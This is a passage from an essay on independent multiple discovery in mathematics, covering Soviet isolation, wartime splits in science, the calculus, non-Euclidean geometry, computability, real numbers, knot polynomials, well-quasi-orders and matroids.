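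This fits the idea that whole bodies of theory depend on particular people, but it is weaker evidence about single theorems. A field with few papers can still contain the main results, and a Soviet topologist who managed to read Milnor's papers had no reason to prove his theorems again. Because some papers did get through, a missing duplicate doesn't always mean that nobody could have produced one.

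Sometimes translations existed but nobody read them. In January 1962, NASA announced that a satellite had discovered a radiation belt with an unexpected boundary. Soviet rockets had found it in 1959, and English translations of Soviet journals had reported it in 1960 and 1961.

When the barrier fell, some American mathematicians discovered how much Soviet work they had missed. Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He then asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems. After 1990 the share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. The share that went to Soviet papers written before the collapse rose to about 40 per cent above its earlier trend. Part of that increase may come from émigrés citing their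 own old work, since 336 Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States.

A rough estimate can be made by assuming that Soviet mathematicians produced results at a steady pace for seventy years, and that the Americans, completely cut off, had a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year of finding any given one, which is Clancy's rate. At the end, the Americans would still have been missing 41 to 54 per cent of the results. The share would be higher if output grew over time, because more of the results would be recent. Clancy likewise infers that most Soviet ideas should have been new to Americans, but doubts that their arrival had "seismic effects" on the quality of mathematics.

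Nobody has checked the figure theorem by theorem. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the émigrés greatly increased the total output of American mathematics, but total output is a poor test of how many Soviet theorems were new. They also found that Americans in fields close to the Soviet ones published less after 1992, as they competed with the émigrés for a limited number of jobs and journal pages. That drop could have kept total output much the same even if many of the theorems were new.

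### Research topics in the First World War

Communities can grow apart much faster than this. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines what happened when the First World War split science into an Allied and a Central camp. Before the war, a German chemistry journal reached the Harvard library about 26 days after publication. By 1917 it took about 500 days. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926. Germany sent 70 delegates to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1912 but none in 1920 or 1924.

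Iaria and colleagues studied papers in medicine, biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics, and found that the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent. Citations to enemy work from before the war did not fall in the same way, so scientists seem to have been unaware of the new papers rather than unwilling to cite them.

They also compared paper titles, using a method that treats "manifold" and "topology" as related because the words tend to appear in the same contexts. For each paper they found the most similar recent title from the author's own country and the most similar one from the enemy camp. After 1914, similarity to the enemy camp fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to similarity at home. Similarity to foreign countries in the same camp did not change significantly by the same measure.

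The two camps' topics drifted apart within a few years, which suggests that discoveries don't simply wait for anyone with the right training. But titles show a paper's subject, not its theorems, and two papers with quite different titles can contain the same lemma. The figures also combine five sciences, so the change in mathematics alone could have been larger or smaller.

The war and the Iron Curtain are imperfect tests of how long a theorem would have been delayed without its discoverer. A proper test would remove one person and leave everything else in place, but a closed border cuts mathematicians off from a whole literature and from the conversations in which they learn which questions are interesting. Even without Cook's work, Edmonds and Karp would still have had the Western papers that led up to the theorem, while Levin had to manage without most of them. Rediscovery across a border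 is therefore likely to be slower than rediscovery by a nearby colleague.

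## Calculus and non-Euclidean geometry: whole theories found more than once

Newton and Leibniz both developed the calculus in the seventeenth century, and at least three people developed non-Euclidean geometry in the early nineteenth. These cases are stronger evidence than Cook and Levin's work that duplicate frameworks are not rare in mathematics. Calculus and non-Euclidean geometry are whole theories, whereas Cook and Levin each added one idea to a theory of computation that both already knew.

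### Tangents and areas before the calculus

Many seventeenth-century mathematicians worked on two problems about curves. One was to find the tangent at a point, the straight line that touches the curve there and shows how steep it is. The other was to find the area under the curve.

In the 1630s Pierre de Fermat circulated a method for finding the steepness of a curve at a point. In modern notation, when *x* increases by a small amount *e*, the curve *y* = *x*² rises by (*x* + *e*)² − *x*², or 2*xe* + *e*². Dividing by *e* gives 2*x* + *e*. Fermat then dropped the remaining *e*, which leaves a steepness of 2*x*.

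In 1635 Bonaventura Cavalieri published a method for finding areas that treats a flat figure as a stack of infinitely many parallel lines. John Wallis turned this into arithmetic in 1656. To find the area under *y* = *x*², he compared the sum of the squares 0, 1, 4 and 9 with four copies of the largest. The ratio is 14/36, or 1/3 + 1/18. The excess over 1/3 shrinks as more squares are included, reaching 1/600 for the squares up to 100², so Wallis concluded that the area under the curve is exactly a third of the rectangle around it.

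Isaac Barrow, who held the Cambridge chair before Newton, published a geometrical theorem in 1670 that connects the two problems. Moving a small distance *e* to the right adds a strip about *y* high and *e* wide to the area under a curve, so the area grows at the rate *y*. To find the area under *y* = *x*², then, one can look for a curve whose steepness is *x*². That curve is *x*³/3, which agrees with Wallis's answer. A few historians have even called Barrow the inventor of the calculus and said that Newton and Leibniz translated his work into algebra. But Barrow treated the theorem as one result among many and did not build a general method of calculation on it.

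### Newton's way and Leibniz's way

Newton and Leibniz both gave general rules for finding the slope of a curve, and both used those rules in reverse to find areas. The title of Leibniz's first paper on the subject stated that fractions and roots, which had obstructed the older methods, would not obstruct his.

Newton thought of a curve as the path of a moving point. Its coordinates *x* and *y* are "fluents", which change with time, and their speeds are "fluxions", written *ẋ* and *ẏ*. In a very short time *o*, *x* grows by *ẋo* and *y* by *ẏo*. For the curve *y* = *x*³ this gives

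*y* + *ẏo* = *x*³ + 3*x*²*ẋo* + 3*xẋ*²*o*² + *ẋ*³*o*³.

Subtracting *y* = *x*³ and dividing by *o* leaves *ẏ* = 3*x*²*ẋ* + 3*xẋ*²*o* + *ẋ*³*o*². Newton then discarded the terms that still contained *o*. The steepness is the ratio of the two speeds, *ẏ*/*ẋ* = 3*x*².

Leibniz wrote *dx* for an infinitely small difference between neighbouring values of *x*, without using a moving point, and treated *d* as an operation with its own rules. If *u* and *v* change by *du* and *dv*, their product changes by *u dv* + *v du* + *du dv*. Leibniz dropped the last term as incomparably smaller than the others, which gives the rule *d*(*uv*) = *u dv* + *v du*. The rule gives *d*(*x*²) = 2*x dx* when applied to *x* times *x*, and *d*(*x*³) = 2*x*² *dx* + *x*² *dx* when applied to *x* times *x*², so *dy*/*dx* = 3*x*² for *y* = *x*³.

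The answers agree, and one can translate any such calculation between the notations. Both methods also discard terms without a satisfactory explanation of why this is allowed. Newton later tried to justify this using the ratio that two quantities approach as they vanish. Mathematicians did not have a rigorous account until the nineteenth century.

### Letters, a copied manuscript and a report

Newton worked out his version of calculus in 1665 and 1666 and showed parts of it to a few people, including John Collins, a bookseller and amateur mathematician, who received the manuscript *De analysi* in 1669. Leibniz developed his own version in Paris in the autumn of 1675, and his dated notes from those weeks already contain the modern signs *d* and ∫.

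In 1676 Newton sent Leibniz two letters through the secretary of the Royal Society. He explained a good deal about infinite series in them, but hid the statement of his fluxion method in an anagram that listed how many times each letter occurred in a Latin sentence. Leibniz replied in 1677 with a fairly open account of the differential calculus.

A visit to London in October 1676 complicates Leibniz's claim to independent discovery. According to History of Information, a website on the history of media and science, he copied out portions of Newton's *De analysi* there. But he did so a year after his Paris notes, and he mostly copied passages about series.

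Leibniz published his calculus in 1684. In the *Principia* of 1687, Newton acknowledged their correspondence and remarked that Leibniz's method hardly differed from his own except in words and symbols. According to the chronology in Hall's *Philosophers at War*, Newton wrote his treatise on the areas of curves in 1691 but published it only in 1704. Some of his work had already appeared in Wallis's books by then, including his dotted-letter notation in 1693.

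The quarrel came later, and supporters did much to start it. In 1699 Nicolas Fatio de Duillier declared Newton the earlier and better inventor. MacTutor's *Charles Bossut on Leibniz and Newton* describes a 1711 letter in which John Keill went further, suggesting that Leibniz had taken Newton's method and changed the notation. Leibniz complained to the Royal Society, which appointed a committee. Newton, the society's president, chose the members and wrote their findings. The society issued the report, the *Commercium epistolicum*, in early 1713, and it favoured Newton.

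Historians now think that Newton and Leibniz discovered calculus independently. Cardona, in *The Newton Leibniz Priority Dispute*, credits Newton as the first discoverer and Leibniz as a close second. The dated manuscripts are much better evidence for independent discovery than the report is against it.

### How independent, and how alike?

Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, but they drew on some of the same books. Both knew work by Wallis, and Leibniz bought Barrow's lectures in 1673. That year Leibniz also found the series π/4 = 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …, which mathematicians in Kerala, in southern India, had found more than a century earlier. They had series for particular quantities but, as far as historians know, no general method for finding tangents and areas. This is what we would expect if isolated people rediscover individual results more readily than whole theories,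 though one comparison proves little.

Whitty quotes the reviewer Brian Blank on "convergence", in which researchers set out in different directions and arrive at the same place. But the contrast between Newton's astronomy and Leibniz's infinitesimals is easy to exaggerate, because Newton's early papers on fluxions are mostly about curves and rarely about planets. Whitty also applies to the calculus the historian Thomas Kuhn's remark about the conservation of energy, that what looked like one discovery made several times was really the rapid and untidy appearance of the parts from which people later assembled a theory. Many parts of the calculus were certainly in circulation by 1670. But Newton and Leibniz each combined the rules for steepness and their reversal into one method, and Newton himself recognised Leibniz's version as nearly the same, so the two men shared a method as well as a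 topic.

Newton kept his calculus largely to himself, while Leibniz promoted his. The Edward Worth Library's *Newton and Leibniz* names the Marquis de l'Hospital in France and the Bernoulli brothers in Basel among the early converts. Johann Bernoulli and others then extended the rules to quantities such as logarithms, which no ordinary algebraic equation can express. Leibniz's notation made this easier, because someone who knows the rules for *d* can apply them without picturing motion. British mathematicians mostly kept Newton's dot notation, partly out of loyalty. In 1812 a group of Cambridge students founded a society to campaign for Leibniz's notation.

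Newton did not publish his discovery, so it hardly pre-empted anyone, and Leibniz made it about nine years later. A single gap is a poor basis for estimating the average delay. If rediscovery happens at a constant rate, a nine-year gap is compatible with an expected delay of anything from about two and a half years to more than three centuries. The effect on publication is clearer, since mathematicians could still have read about the calculus in 1684 without Newton, but without Leibniz they might have waited until 1693 or 1704 and would then have had Newton's less convenient version.

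### Two thousand years on one postulate

Around 300 BC Euclid based his geometry on five postulates. Four are short, such as the postulate that all right angles are equal. The fifth is that if a line crosses two others and the interior angles on one side add up to less than two right angles, the two lines will meet on that side when extended far enough. An equivalent version, Playfair's axiom, is that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point not on it.

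Mathematicians felt that Euclid's fifth postulate was so complicated that it ought to be a theorem, and they tried to derive it from the other four. MacTutor's *Non-Euclidean geometry* recounts a long series of failures, in which the usual mistake was to assume something "obvious" that turned out to be equivalent to the postulate. In 1663, for example, Wallis assumed that every triangle has larger and smaller copies with the same angles. The French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre worked on the problem for about forty years. According to Shakirova's *N.I. Lobachevsky and the Fifth Postulate of Euclide*, he admitted in nearly every new edition of his textbook that the previous proofs were wrong and offered new ones.

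Some assumed that the postulate was false and tried to derive a contradiction. In a book published in 1733, the Italian priest Gerolamo Saccheri drew a four-sided figure with two equal sides at right angles to its base. The two upper angles must be equal, and the fifth postulate is equivalent to the claim that they are right angles. Saccheri ruled out obtuse angles. Assuming that the angles were acute, he proved theorem after theorem, and finally rejected the assumption without a valid proof, calling it "repugnant to the nature of the straight line".

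Johann Lambert, a Swiss mathematician, studied the same problem in 1766 and was more cautious. Rose (2023) explains in *Notes on Bolyai's Appendix Demonstrating the Absolute Science of Space* that Lambert saw that acute angles would make it impossible for two triangles of different sizes to have the same angles. There would then be a natural unit of length. Lambert complained that astronomy would become "an evil task", but did not claim to have found a contradiction.

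### The same geometry several times

János Bolyai, a Hungarian army officer, began by trying to prove the postulate, against the advice of his father Farkas, who had wasted years on it. In 1823 János wrote home that he had created a new world out of nothing. Farkas urged him to publish quickly, since ideas whose time has come appear in many places at once, "like violets in spring". But János's account appeared only in 1832, as a 24-page appendix to a textbook by his father.

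Nikolai Lobachevsky, a professor at Kazan in Russia, presented his version to colleagues in February 1826. Shakirova reports that the lecture's title still promised a rigorous proof of the theorem on parallels, that the appointed reviewers never submitted an opinion, and that the text has not survived. Lobachevsky published the theory in Russian in a local journal in 1829, and the Academy of Sciences in St Petersburg rejected it. He later tried again in French and German.

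Both men kept Euclid's other postulates and assumed that more than one line through a given point fails to meet a given line. It follows that the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Suppose *P* is a point above a line, and *F* is the point on the line directly below it. A second line starts along *PF* and turns around *P*. It meets the first line at a point *Q*, which moves further away until, at some angle, the lines no longer meet. In Euclid's geometry that angle is 90 degrees, but in the new geometry it is smaller, say 80.

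Now consider the triangle *PFQ*. Its angle at *F* is 90 degrees, its angle at *P* is always less than 80, and its angle at *Q* shrinks towards zero as *Q* moves away. For a distant *Q* the total is therefore close to 170 degrees. Lobachevsky had proved in 1817 that if the angles of even one triangle add up to 180 degrees, those of every triangle do. Since this triangle falls short, every triangle must. (That lemma was itself a rediscovery. Saccheri had it in 1733, and Shakirova says that Legendre reached it ten years after Lobachevsky.)

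Bolyai and Lobachevsky also found the same formula for the angle at which the lines stop meeting. If *P* is at a distance *a* from the line, the angle θ satisfies

tan(θ/2) = e^(−*a*/*k*),

where *k* is a fixed length that the postulates do not determine. When *a* equals *k*, the angle is about 40 degrees. When *a* is a thousandth of *k*, it is 89.94 degrees, so if *k* is enormous, nobody could tell the difference by drawing triangles. Since the two theories agree on such formulas, a historian needs much less judgement to call them the same theory than in the case of the calculus.

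Bolyai worked out which theorems hold whether or not the fifth postulate is true, and showed how to construct a square with the same area as certain circles if the postulate is false. Lobachevsky did more with the analysis, calculating lengths, areas and volumes, and used the position of the star Sirius to argue that *k* must be very large.

The German mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss had also come to believe in the new geometry by about 1817 but told only friends. Ferdinand Schweikart, a professor of law, wrote a one-page memorandum in 1818 describing an "astral geometry" in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than two right angles. His nephew Franz Taurinus took the standard formulas for triangles on a sphere and made the radius an imaginary number. This gave the correct formulas of the new geometry, which he published in 1826. Taurinus admitted that they were logically consistent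 but remained sure that Euclid's geometry was the true one.

| Person | Had the new geometry by | Published | Connection with Gauss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss | about 1817 | never | |
| Schweikart | 1818 | never | sent him the memorandum |
| Bolyai | 1823 | 1832 | son of his student friend |
| Lobachevsky | 1826 | 1829 | pupil of his school friend |
| Taurinus | 1826, formulas only | 1826 | exchanged letters with him |

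It is unclear how much of the theory Gauss had worked out. When Farkas Bolyai sent him the appendix, Gauss replied in 1832 that he could not praise it without praising himself, since its contents coincided almost entirely with his own thoughts of the past thirty years or more. His 1824 letter to Taurinus shows that he already considered the new geometry consistent. But only a few theorems on parallels survive among his papers, and Rose doubts that he had proved everything in the appendix. *From Euclid to Riemann and Beyond* (2019) adds that Gauss dealt only with the plane, whereas Bolyai and Lobachevsky worked in three dimensions.

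Gauss began writing his ideas down in 1831 but stopped when Bolyai's appendix arrived, pleased to be spared the trouble. Historians know about this pre-emption only from his letters. Lobachevsky's 1829 paper pre-empted nobody, because hardly anyone outside Kazan read it. Bolyai did not see Lobachevsky's work until 1848. The list of discoverers is therefore probably more complete than usual. It contains four people who made the discovery within about ten years of each other, after two thousand years in which nobody had.

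### Was Gauss the common source?

Everyone in the table had some connection with Gauss, so their discoveries may not have been independent. Felix Klein was certain that Gauss had prompted both Bolyai's and Lobachevsky's research. George Halsted, who translated both men's work into English, ridiculed this claim as a Göttingen legend. Sondow (2014), in *Gauss and the Eccentric Halsted*, shows that Halsted was not impartial either. He had accused Gauss of driving a son into exile in Colorado, but the son had left home by choice and had never been to Colorado.

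The supposed link between Gauss and Lobachevsky is Martin Bartels, who had been friends with Gauss since primary school and taught Lobachevsky mathematics at Kazan. Reich and Roussanova, in *Carl Friedrich Gauss' Correspondents in the Baltics*, count five surviving letters from Bartels to Gauss, only one of them from Kazan. Shakirova cites the historian Veniamin Kagan, who held that the correspondence was personal and contained no mathematics.

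Accounts differ on whether Bartels taught Lobachevsky about the fifth postulate. Lit2Go's *Non-Euclidean Geometry* claims that, judging by Lobachevsky's lecture notes, Bartels never mentioned it to him. Shakirova thinks Bartels discussed it in his lectures on the history of mathematics, and MacTutor's *Nikolai Ivanovich Lobachevsky* considers those lectures a likely stimulus because their textbook covered Euclid's parallels in detail. Even if Shakirova is right, Lobachevsky would have learned only the problem from Bartels, and it was already well known. Shakirova repeats a count of about thirty works on parallels published in German and French alone in 1813 and 1814.

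The dates are the strongest evidence against the idea that Lobachevsky learned of Gauss's work through Bartels. Bartels left for Kazan in 1807, when Gauss was still hoping to prove the postulate. As late as 1813 Gauss wrote that mathematicians had got no further than Euclid, so he had no new geometry to pass on. Lobachevsky was still looking for a proof in his lectures of 1815 to 1817, which would have been odd if he had known that Gauss had given up on finding one. Bartels also never had a high opinion of the new geometry.

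János Bolyai was linked to Gauss through his father, Farkas, who had discussed parallels with Gauss when they were students. *János Bolyai, Carl Friedrich Gauss, Nikolai Lobachevsky and the New Geometry* (2023) mentions that Farkas sent Gauss a proof of the parallel postulate in 1804 and that Gauss found a mistake in it. Farkas was therefore well placed to pass on the problem and a warning, but in a poor position to pass on the solution, because he did not accept it. Publication took so long partly because he could not see why an undetermined length such as *k* should appear in his son's formulas. Gauss had described just such a constant to Taurinus in 1824, so it should not have puzzled Farkas if he had been relaying Gauss's ideas. For a while, János believed instead that his father had leaked his work to Gauss.

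Taurinus should not count as independent, since he learned of the new geometry from his uncle Schweikart and wrote to Gauss about it. Schweikart probably should, because he sent Gauss the memorandum to ask for his opinion. However, he had cited Saccheri and Lambert in an 1807 book, and most of his memorandum follows from their theorems.

Gauss may have done more for non-Euclidean geometry as a reader than as a discoverer. Almost everyone ignored both publications. Gauss read Lobachevsky's German booklet by early 1841 and had him elected to the learned society in Göttingen, which *Lobachevsky's Views of Geometry* (2026) calls the first decisive step towards wider acceptance. Most mathematicians took an interest only after Gauss died in 1855 and his letters on the subject were published. Without Gauss, Lobachevsky would still have published the theory in Kazan in 1829, but mathematicians might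 have ignored it for much longer.

### Why these two frameworks had several founders

Non-Euclidean geometry grew out of a specific problem, which was to prove Euclid's fifth postulate from his other postulates. Mathematicians agreed on what would count as a proof, and one obvious strategy was to assume the postulate was false and look for a contradiction. Anyone who did this carefully was already proving theorems of the new geometry, and Saccheri developed a good part of it while trying to prove the postulate. The remaining step was to stop expecting a contradiction, and each failed proof made that a little easier. Lobachevsky wrote that two thousand years of fruitless attempts had made him suspect that the fifth postulate did not follow from the others.

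Bolyai and Lobachevsky had found no contradiction in their new geometry, but they had not proved that none existed. Eugenio Beltrami came close in 1868 by describing a curved surface, inside ordinary Euclidean space, on which the shortest paths behave like the straight lines of the new geometry. Klein completed the argument in 1871, showing that a contradiction in the new geometry would also be a contradiction in Euclid's, so nobody could derive the fifth postulate from the other four. MacTutor therefore places the breakthrough of the 1820s in the belief that such a geometry was possible. Such a belief is harder to date than a theorem, and two people can hold it with very different amounts of proof, as Gauss and Bolyai did.

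The calculus grew out of many separate problems about tangents, areas and maxima. By the 1660s, mathematicians had solved a great many of these one at a time, and the solutions resembled each other. Fermat's trick of dividing by *e* and then dropping it worked on one curve after another, and Wallis's results for areas reversed the calculation of slopes. A mathematician who knew enough examples could notice that they were all instances of one procedure, and Barrow had nearly done so.

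In both cases, many people were working on the same problems long before anyone had the framework, and those problems led towards it. The claim that mathematicians rarely duplicate frameworks is therefore too broad. It could still be true of frameworks that no shared problem leads to, and Cantor's set theory may be one of these. This argument risks being circular, because with hindsight one can find problems that seem to lead to almost any successful theory. To guard against this, one can check who was working on those problems beforehand. Fermat and Cavalieri were working on the problems behind the calculus in the 1630s, a generation before Newton, and Saccheri published on the problem behind non-Euclidean geometry ninety years before Bolyai's letter.

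## Definitions that several people arrived at

Several people may prove the same conjecture independently because anyone can read it and work on it. Nobody announces a missing definition, so it is less obvious why two people would write down the same one. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus from a shared set of problems about curves. People who arrive at the same single definition may have been trying to prove a theorem that can't be proved without it, or to generalise the same recent discovery. Some definitions also describe a structure that turns up in many parts of mathematics, so people in different fields find it separately.

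### Computability in 1936

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would determine whether any given statement of a basic system of logic is valid, meaning true however one interprets its terms. A logician could solve this decision problem by producing a procedure that other people would recognise as mechanical. But anyone trying to prove that no such procedure exists had to rule out every possible one, including those nobody had thought of. That required a definition of "mechanical procedure", which Hilbert and Ackermann hadn't asked for.

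Alonzo Church, in Princeton, used the lambda calculus, a notation in which everything is a function and computing means substituting arguments into functions. The number 2, for example, is the function that applies a function *f* twice, turning *x* into *f*(*f*(*x*)). Adding 3 and 2 means applying *f* three times and then twice more. Church proposed that a function on the whole numbers is calculable exactly when it can be written in this notation.

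Alan Turing, in Cambridge, started from a person calculating on paper. He argued that such a person can distinguish only finitely many symbols, be in only finitely many states of mind and take in only a small part of the page at once. This led him to a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, according to a finite table of rules. Emil Post, in New York, imagined a worker moving along an endless row of boxes. The worker follows a numbered list of directions, which can be to mark a box, erase the mark, step left or right, or check whether the present box is marked.

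Turing had finished a draft of his own paper by the time Church's reached Cambridge in May 1936. Post knew Church's work but not Turing's, although the worker he described is almost the same device as Turing's machine. Church and Turing each proved that no mechanical procedure solves the decision problem, so the answer would have come only months later if either of them had not worked on it. Post had reached similar conclusions about unsolvable problems in the early 1920s but didn't publish them at the time.

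In an appendix dated August 1936, Turing sketched a proof that his definition agrees with Church's, and he published it in full the next year. The proof shows that each system can imitate the other. A machine can keep a lambda expression on its tape, find a function with an argument beside it, copy the argument into the right places and repeat until nothing is left to substitute. To imitate a machine in the lambda calculus, one codes the symbols on the tape, the machine's state and its position as a single whole number. Each step of the machine then turns one number into another by simple arithmetic. The lambda calculus can express this arithmetic and the instruction to repeat it until the machine stops.

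No proof can establish that a formal definition matches an informal idea, so logicians had to look for other evidence. Church already knew that his definition agreed with a third one, the general recursive functions, which Kurt Gödel had presented in 1934. He took the agreement between such different definitions as a reason to believe both were right.

An earlier candidate, the class of functions now called primitive recursive, had failed to include every computable function. Hilbert's circle studied these functions in the 1920s, which are built up from simple steps by a limited kind of repetition. Ackermann found a function outside this class that anyone could compute with enough patience. More generally, if *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ and so on is a list of all the functions in such a class, then *g*(*n*) = *f*ₙ(*n*) + 1 differs from each of them, and one can compute *g* by following the list.

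Church's student Stephen Kleene later recalled trying to refute Church's definition with a diagonal argument, which would list the functions it covers and construct a computable function that differs from the *n*th one, *f*ₙ, at *n*. When the attempt failed, he became a supporter of the definition overnight. Some lambda expressions never finish computing, and no mechanical procedure can pick out exactly those that give an answer for every number. A list of all the expressions therefore includes some for which *f*ₙ(*n*) has no value, and nobody can remove them mechanically to make the argument work.

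Gödel told Church that defining effective calculability as lambda-definability was "thoroughly unsatisfactory", and he accepted that the concept had been captured only after reading Turing. His caution was reasonable, since two definitions can agree because they share a limitation. The agreement between definitions became more persuasive once Turing supported his with an argument about what a human calculator can do. Post preferred to treat the equivalence of the formal and informal notions as a working hypothesis.

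### The real numbers around 1872

Mathematicians used the number line in calculus for two centuries before they defined the points on it. Fractions leave gaps, since no fraction has a square of 2, but the basic theorems of calculus require a line without gaps. One is that a quantity that keeps growing but never passes a fixed bound must approach a limit. While teaching in Zurich in 1858, Richard Dedekind realised that he could justify this theorem only by appealing to a picture.

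Dedekind filled each gap with a cut, which divides all the fractions into a lower set and an upper set. For √2, the upper set contains the positive fractions whose square is more than 2, and the lower set contains the rest. Georg Cantor and the French mathematician Charles Méray used sequences instead. The numbers 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on get closer and closer to each other. This sequence represents √2, as does every other sequence of fractions whose difference from it shrinks to zero. Méray published his version in 1869, and Cantor and Dedekind published theirs in 1872. Dedekind received Cantor's paper while he was writing his preface.

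Either construction is easy to convert into the other. A sequence defines a cut whose lower set contains every fraction that the sequence eventually stays above by some fixed amount, and whose upper set contains the rest. To turn a cut into a sequence, we take one fraction from each set and repeatedly halve the interval between them, each time keeping the half that has one end in each set. The left-hand ends form a suitable sequence.

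Cantor wanted a definition of the real numbers for a theorem about trigonometric series, and Dedekind wanted one for the foundations of calculus, but both knew beforehand how the numbers had to behave. It had to be possible to add, multiply and compare them, and there could be no gaps. Mathematicians later proved that these requirements determine the system completely, so any two successful constructions had to agree. Defining the real numbers was therefore close to solving a problem that had already been posed, and it is not very surprising that several people did it.

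### The knot polynomial of 1984

Nobody had been looking for the HOMFLY polynomial as a tool for proving something else. Its name comes from the initials of the six mathematicians who published it jointly. Vaughan Jones had been studying von Neumann algebras, which come from the mathematics of quantum theory, and had found equations in them that resembled the rules for braids. In May 1984, after talking to the knot theorist Joan Birman, he realised that the equations gave a new polynomial for knots.

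Jones's polynomial and Alexander's both obey a rule of the same form. Choose a direction of travel along the knot and pick one crossing in the drawing. Let *L*₊ be the drawing with a right-handed crossing at that place and *L*₋ the drawing with a left-handed one. In *L*₀ the strands are cut and rejoined, following the direction of travel, so that they no longer cross. If *z* is short for √*t* − 1/√*t*, the rules are

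Alexander: *A*(*L*₊) − *A*(*L*₋) = *z* × *A*(*L*₀)

Jones: *t*⁻¹ × *V*(*L*₊) − *t* × *V*(*L*₋) = *z* × *V*(*L*₀).

Anyone who saw the two rules side by side was likely to wonder which other coefficients would work. The answer of 1984 was

*a* × *P*(*L*₊) − *a*⁻¹ × *P*(*L*₋) = *z* × *P*(*L*₀),

where *a* and *z* can now vary separately and *P* is 1 for a plain circle. Setting *a* = 1 gives Alexander's rule, and setting *a* = *t*⁻¹ gives Jones's, with *z* as before.

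The trefoil is the simplest knot that one can't undo. Changing one of its three crossings turns it into a plain circle, and removing the crossing leaves two linked rings. Applying the rule again to the rings gives

*P* = 2*a*⁻² − *a*⁻⁴ + *z*²*a*⁻²

for the right-handed trefoil. The left-handed one has 2*a*² − *a*⁴ + *z*²*a*², so the two are different knots. When *a* = 1 both expressions become 1 + *z*², so Alexander's polynomial is the same for both. The difficult part, which each group had to prove, is that the result never depends on the drawing or on the order in which one picks the crossings.

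A reader commenting on *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?* points out that someone could easily have found the polynomial through this rule in the 1960s. Alexander had mentioned his own version of the rule in 1928, but with only one example, nobody had much reason to think the coefficients could be anything else. Jones's rule was a second example, and four groups found the generalisation within about five months.

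The comment also quotes the editors, who thought that printing all four announcements and printing none were both unsatisfactory. The joint paper was a compromise, with an introduction by a neutral writer followed by the four groups' sections.

Publishing jointly was fair to the rivals, but it makes the case harder to count, since their paper looks like an ordinary collaboration in a citation database. The same thing happened with another generalisation of a recent definition. A computer that guesses succeeds if at least one guess works. In 1976, a paper by Ashok Chandra and Larry Stockmeyer and another by Dexter Kozen defined a machine that can also require every guess to work. The three later combined their work in a single article.

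### A frequently discovered concept

In the title of a 1972 survey, Joseph Kruskal called well-quasi-ordering "a frequently discovered concept". A quasi-order is a way of comparing things in which everything is at most itself, and if *A* is at most *B* and *B* is at most *C*, then *A* is at most *C*. Some pairs may not be comparable. A quasi-order is a well-quasi-order if every infinite sequence contains an item that is at most some later item.

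Let one pair of whole numbers (*a*, *b*), including 0, be at most another pair (*c*, *d*) when *a* ≤ *c* and *b* ≤ *d*. This order is a well quasi-order, which means that every infinite sequence of pairs has a later pair at least as large as an earlier one. Suppose a sequence starts with (2, 1) and has no such later pair. Every pair after the first must have 0 or 1 as its first number or 0 as its second, so it lies on one of three lines. Once the sequence has used a pair on a line, only the finitely many smaller pairs on that line remain, so the sequence must eventually stop. *Well quasi-orders and the functional interpretation* (2017) gives the whole numbers ordered by divisibility as an order without this property. No prime divides another, so the primes form an infinite sequence in which no term divides a later one.

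The property is useful because it allows a finite list to describe an infinite collection. If a collection of pairs contains everything above each of its members, finitely many smallest pairs describe it. Brignall and Vatter (2021) note in *Labelled Well-Quasi-Order for Permutation Classes* that Dickson used a special case of this in 1913. In 1952 Graham Higman studied the property in abstract algebra as the "finite basis property". He recorded that Paul Erdős and Richard Rado had proved cases of one of his theorems, and that Bernhard Neumann had independently proved another.

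In the 1940s Andrew Vázsonyi gave people a common target by conjecturing that every infinite sequence of finite trees, meaning connected networks without loops, contains one that fits inside a later one. Kruskal and Tarkowski each proved this in 1960, according to Smolík (2026) in *Types of well-founded trees and the homomorphism order*.

The name remained unsettled for decades. Brignall and Vatter mention "well-partially-ordered", "partially well-ordered" and the French *belordonné*. They also describe a stronger version of the property for labelled objects. Maurice Pouzet made it explicit in 1972, and Guoli Ding rediscovered it in 1992.

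Better-quasi-orders, a related concept, seem to have had only one inventor, Crispin Nash-Williams, who defined them in 1965. Some natural constructions with infinite objects turn a well-quasi-order into an order that isn't one, and better-quasi-orders don't have this defect. *Towards Better* (Pequignot 2016) calls the definition "complicated but ingenious". Mathematicians in several fields can run into the simpler property by accident, but they are unlikely to write down the complicated one without knowing what they want it for. This fits the idea that simple structures are found more often, though one pair of concepts can't establish a general rule.

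### Matroids

A matroid is an abstract version of independence. It consists of a finite set, some of whose subsets count as independent. *The Coming of the Matroids* (Cunningham, 2012) defines it by two conditions: every subset of an independent set is independent, and within any part of the finite set, all the independent subsets that can't be enlarged have the same size.

A set of edges in a graph is called independent if it contains no closed loop. In a triangle, any two edges are independent, but all three together are not. A set of vectors is called independent if none of them is a linear combination of the others. Among the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), any two are independent, but all three together are not, because the third is the sum of the first two. The triangle and the vectors therefore have the same matroid, which records which sets are independent, and a theorem about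 matroids applies to both.

Hassler Whitney, at Harvard, published the definition of a matroid in 1935 after seeing a resemblance between graphs and vectors. Takeo Nakasawa published an equivalent theory in Japan the same year. His axioms described when a certain kind of product of vectors is zero, which happens exactly when the vectors are dependent. Nakasawa connected his theory with Whitney's in 1936, but he wrote only four papers, and his work remained almost unknown until recent decades.

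Whitney's paper also attracted little attention at first. When Jack Edmonds organised the first conference on matroids in 1964, he could find no more than six people who had heard the word "matroid". One participant, Gian-Carlo Rota, campaigned for the name "combinatorial geometry" instead, and for a while in the 1970s it seemed to be replacing the old one.

An earlier version of the matroid appeared in 1906, when the philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead published a theory of dimension in a memoir on the material world. In *Simple matroids and Alfred North Whitehead’s theory of dimension (1906)*, Hales (2026) proves that a modest reconstruction of the theory corresponds to simple matroids, those in which any two elements are independent.

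| Idea | Matroid theory | Whitehead |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that depends on a given set | closure | common region |
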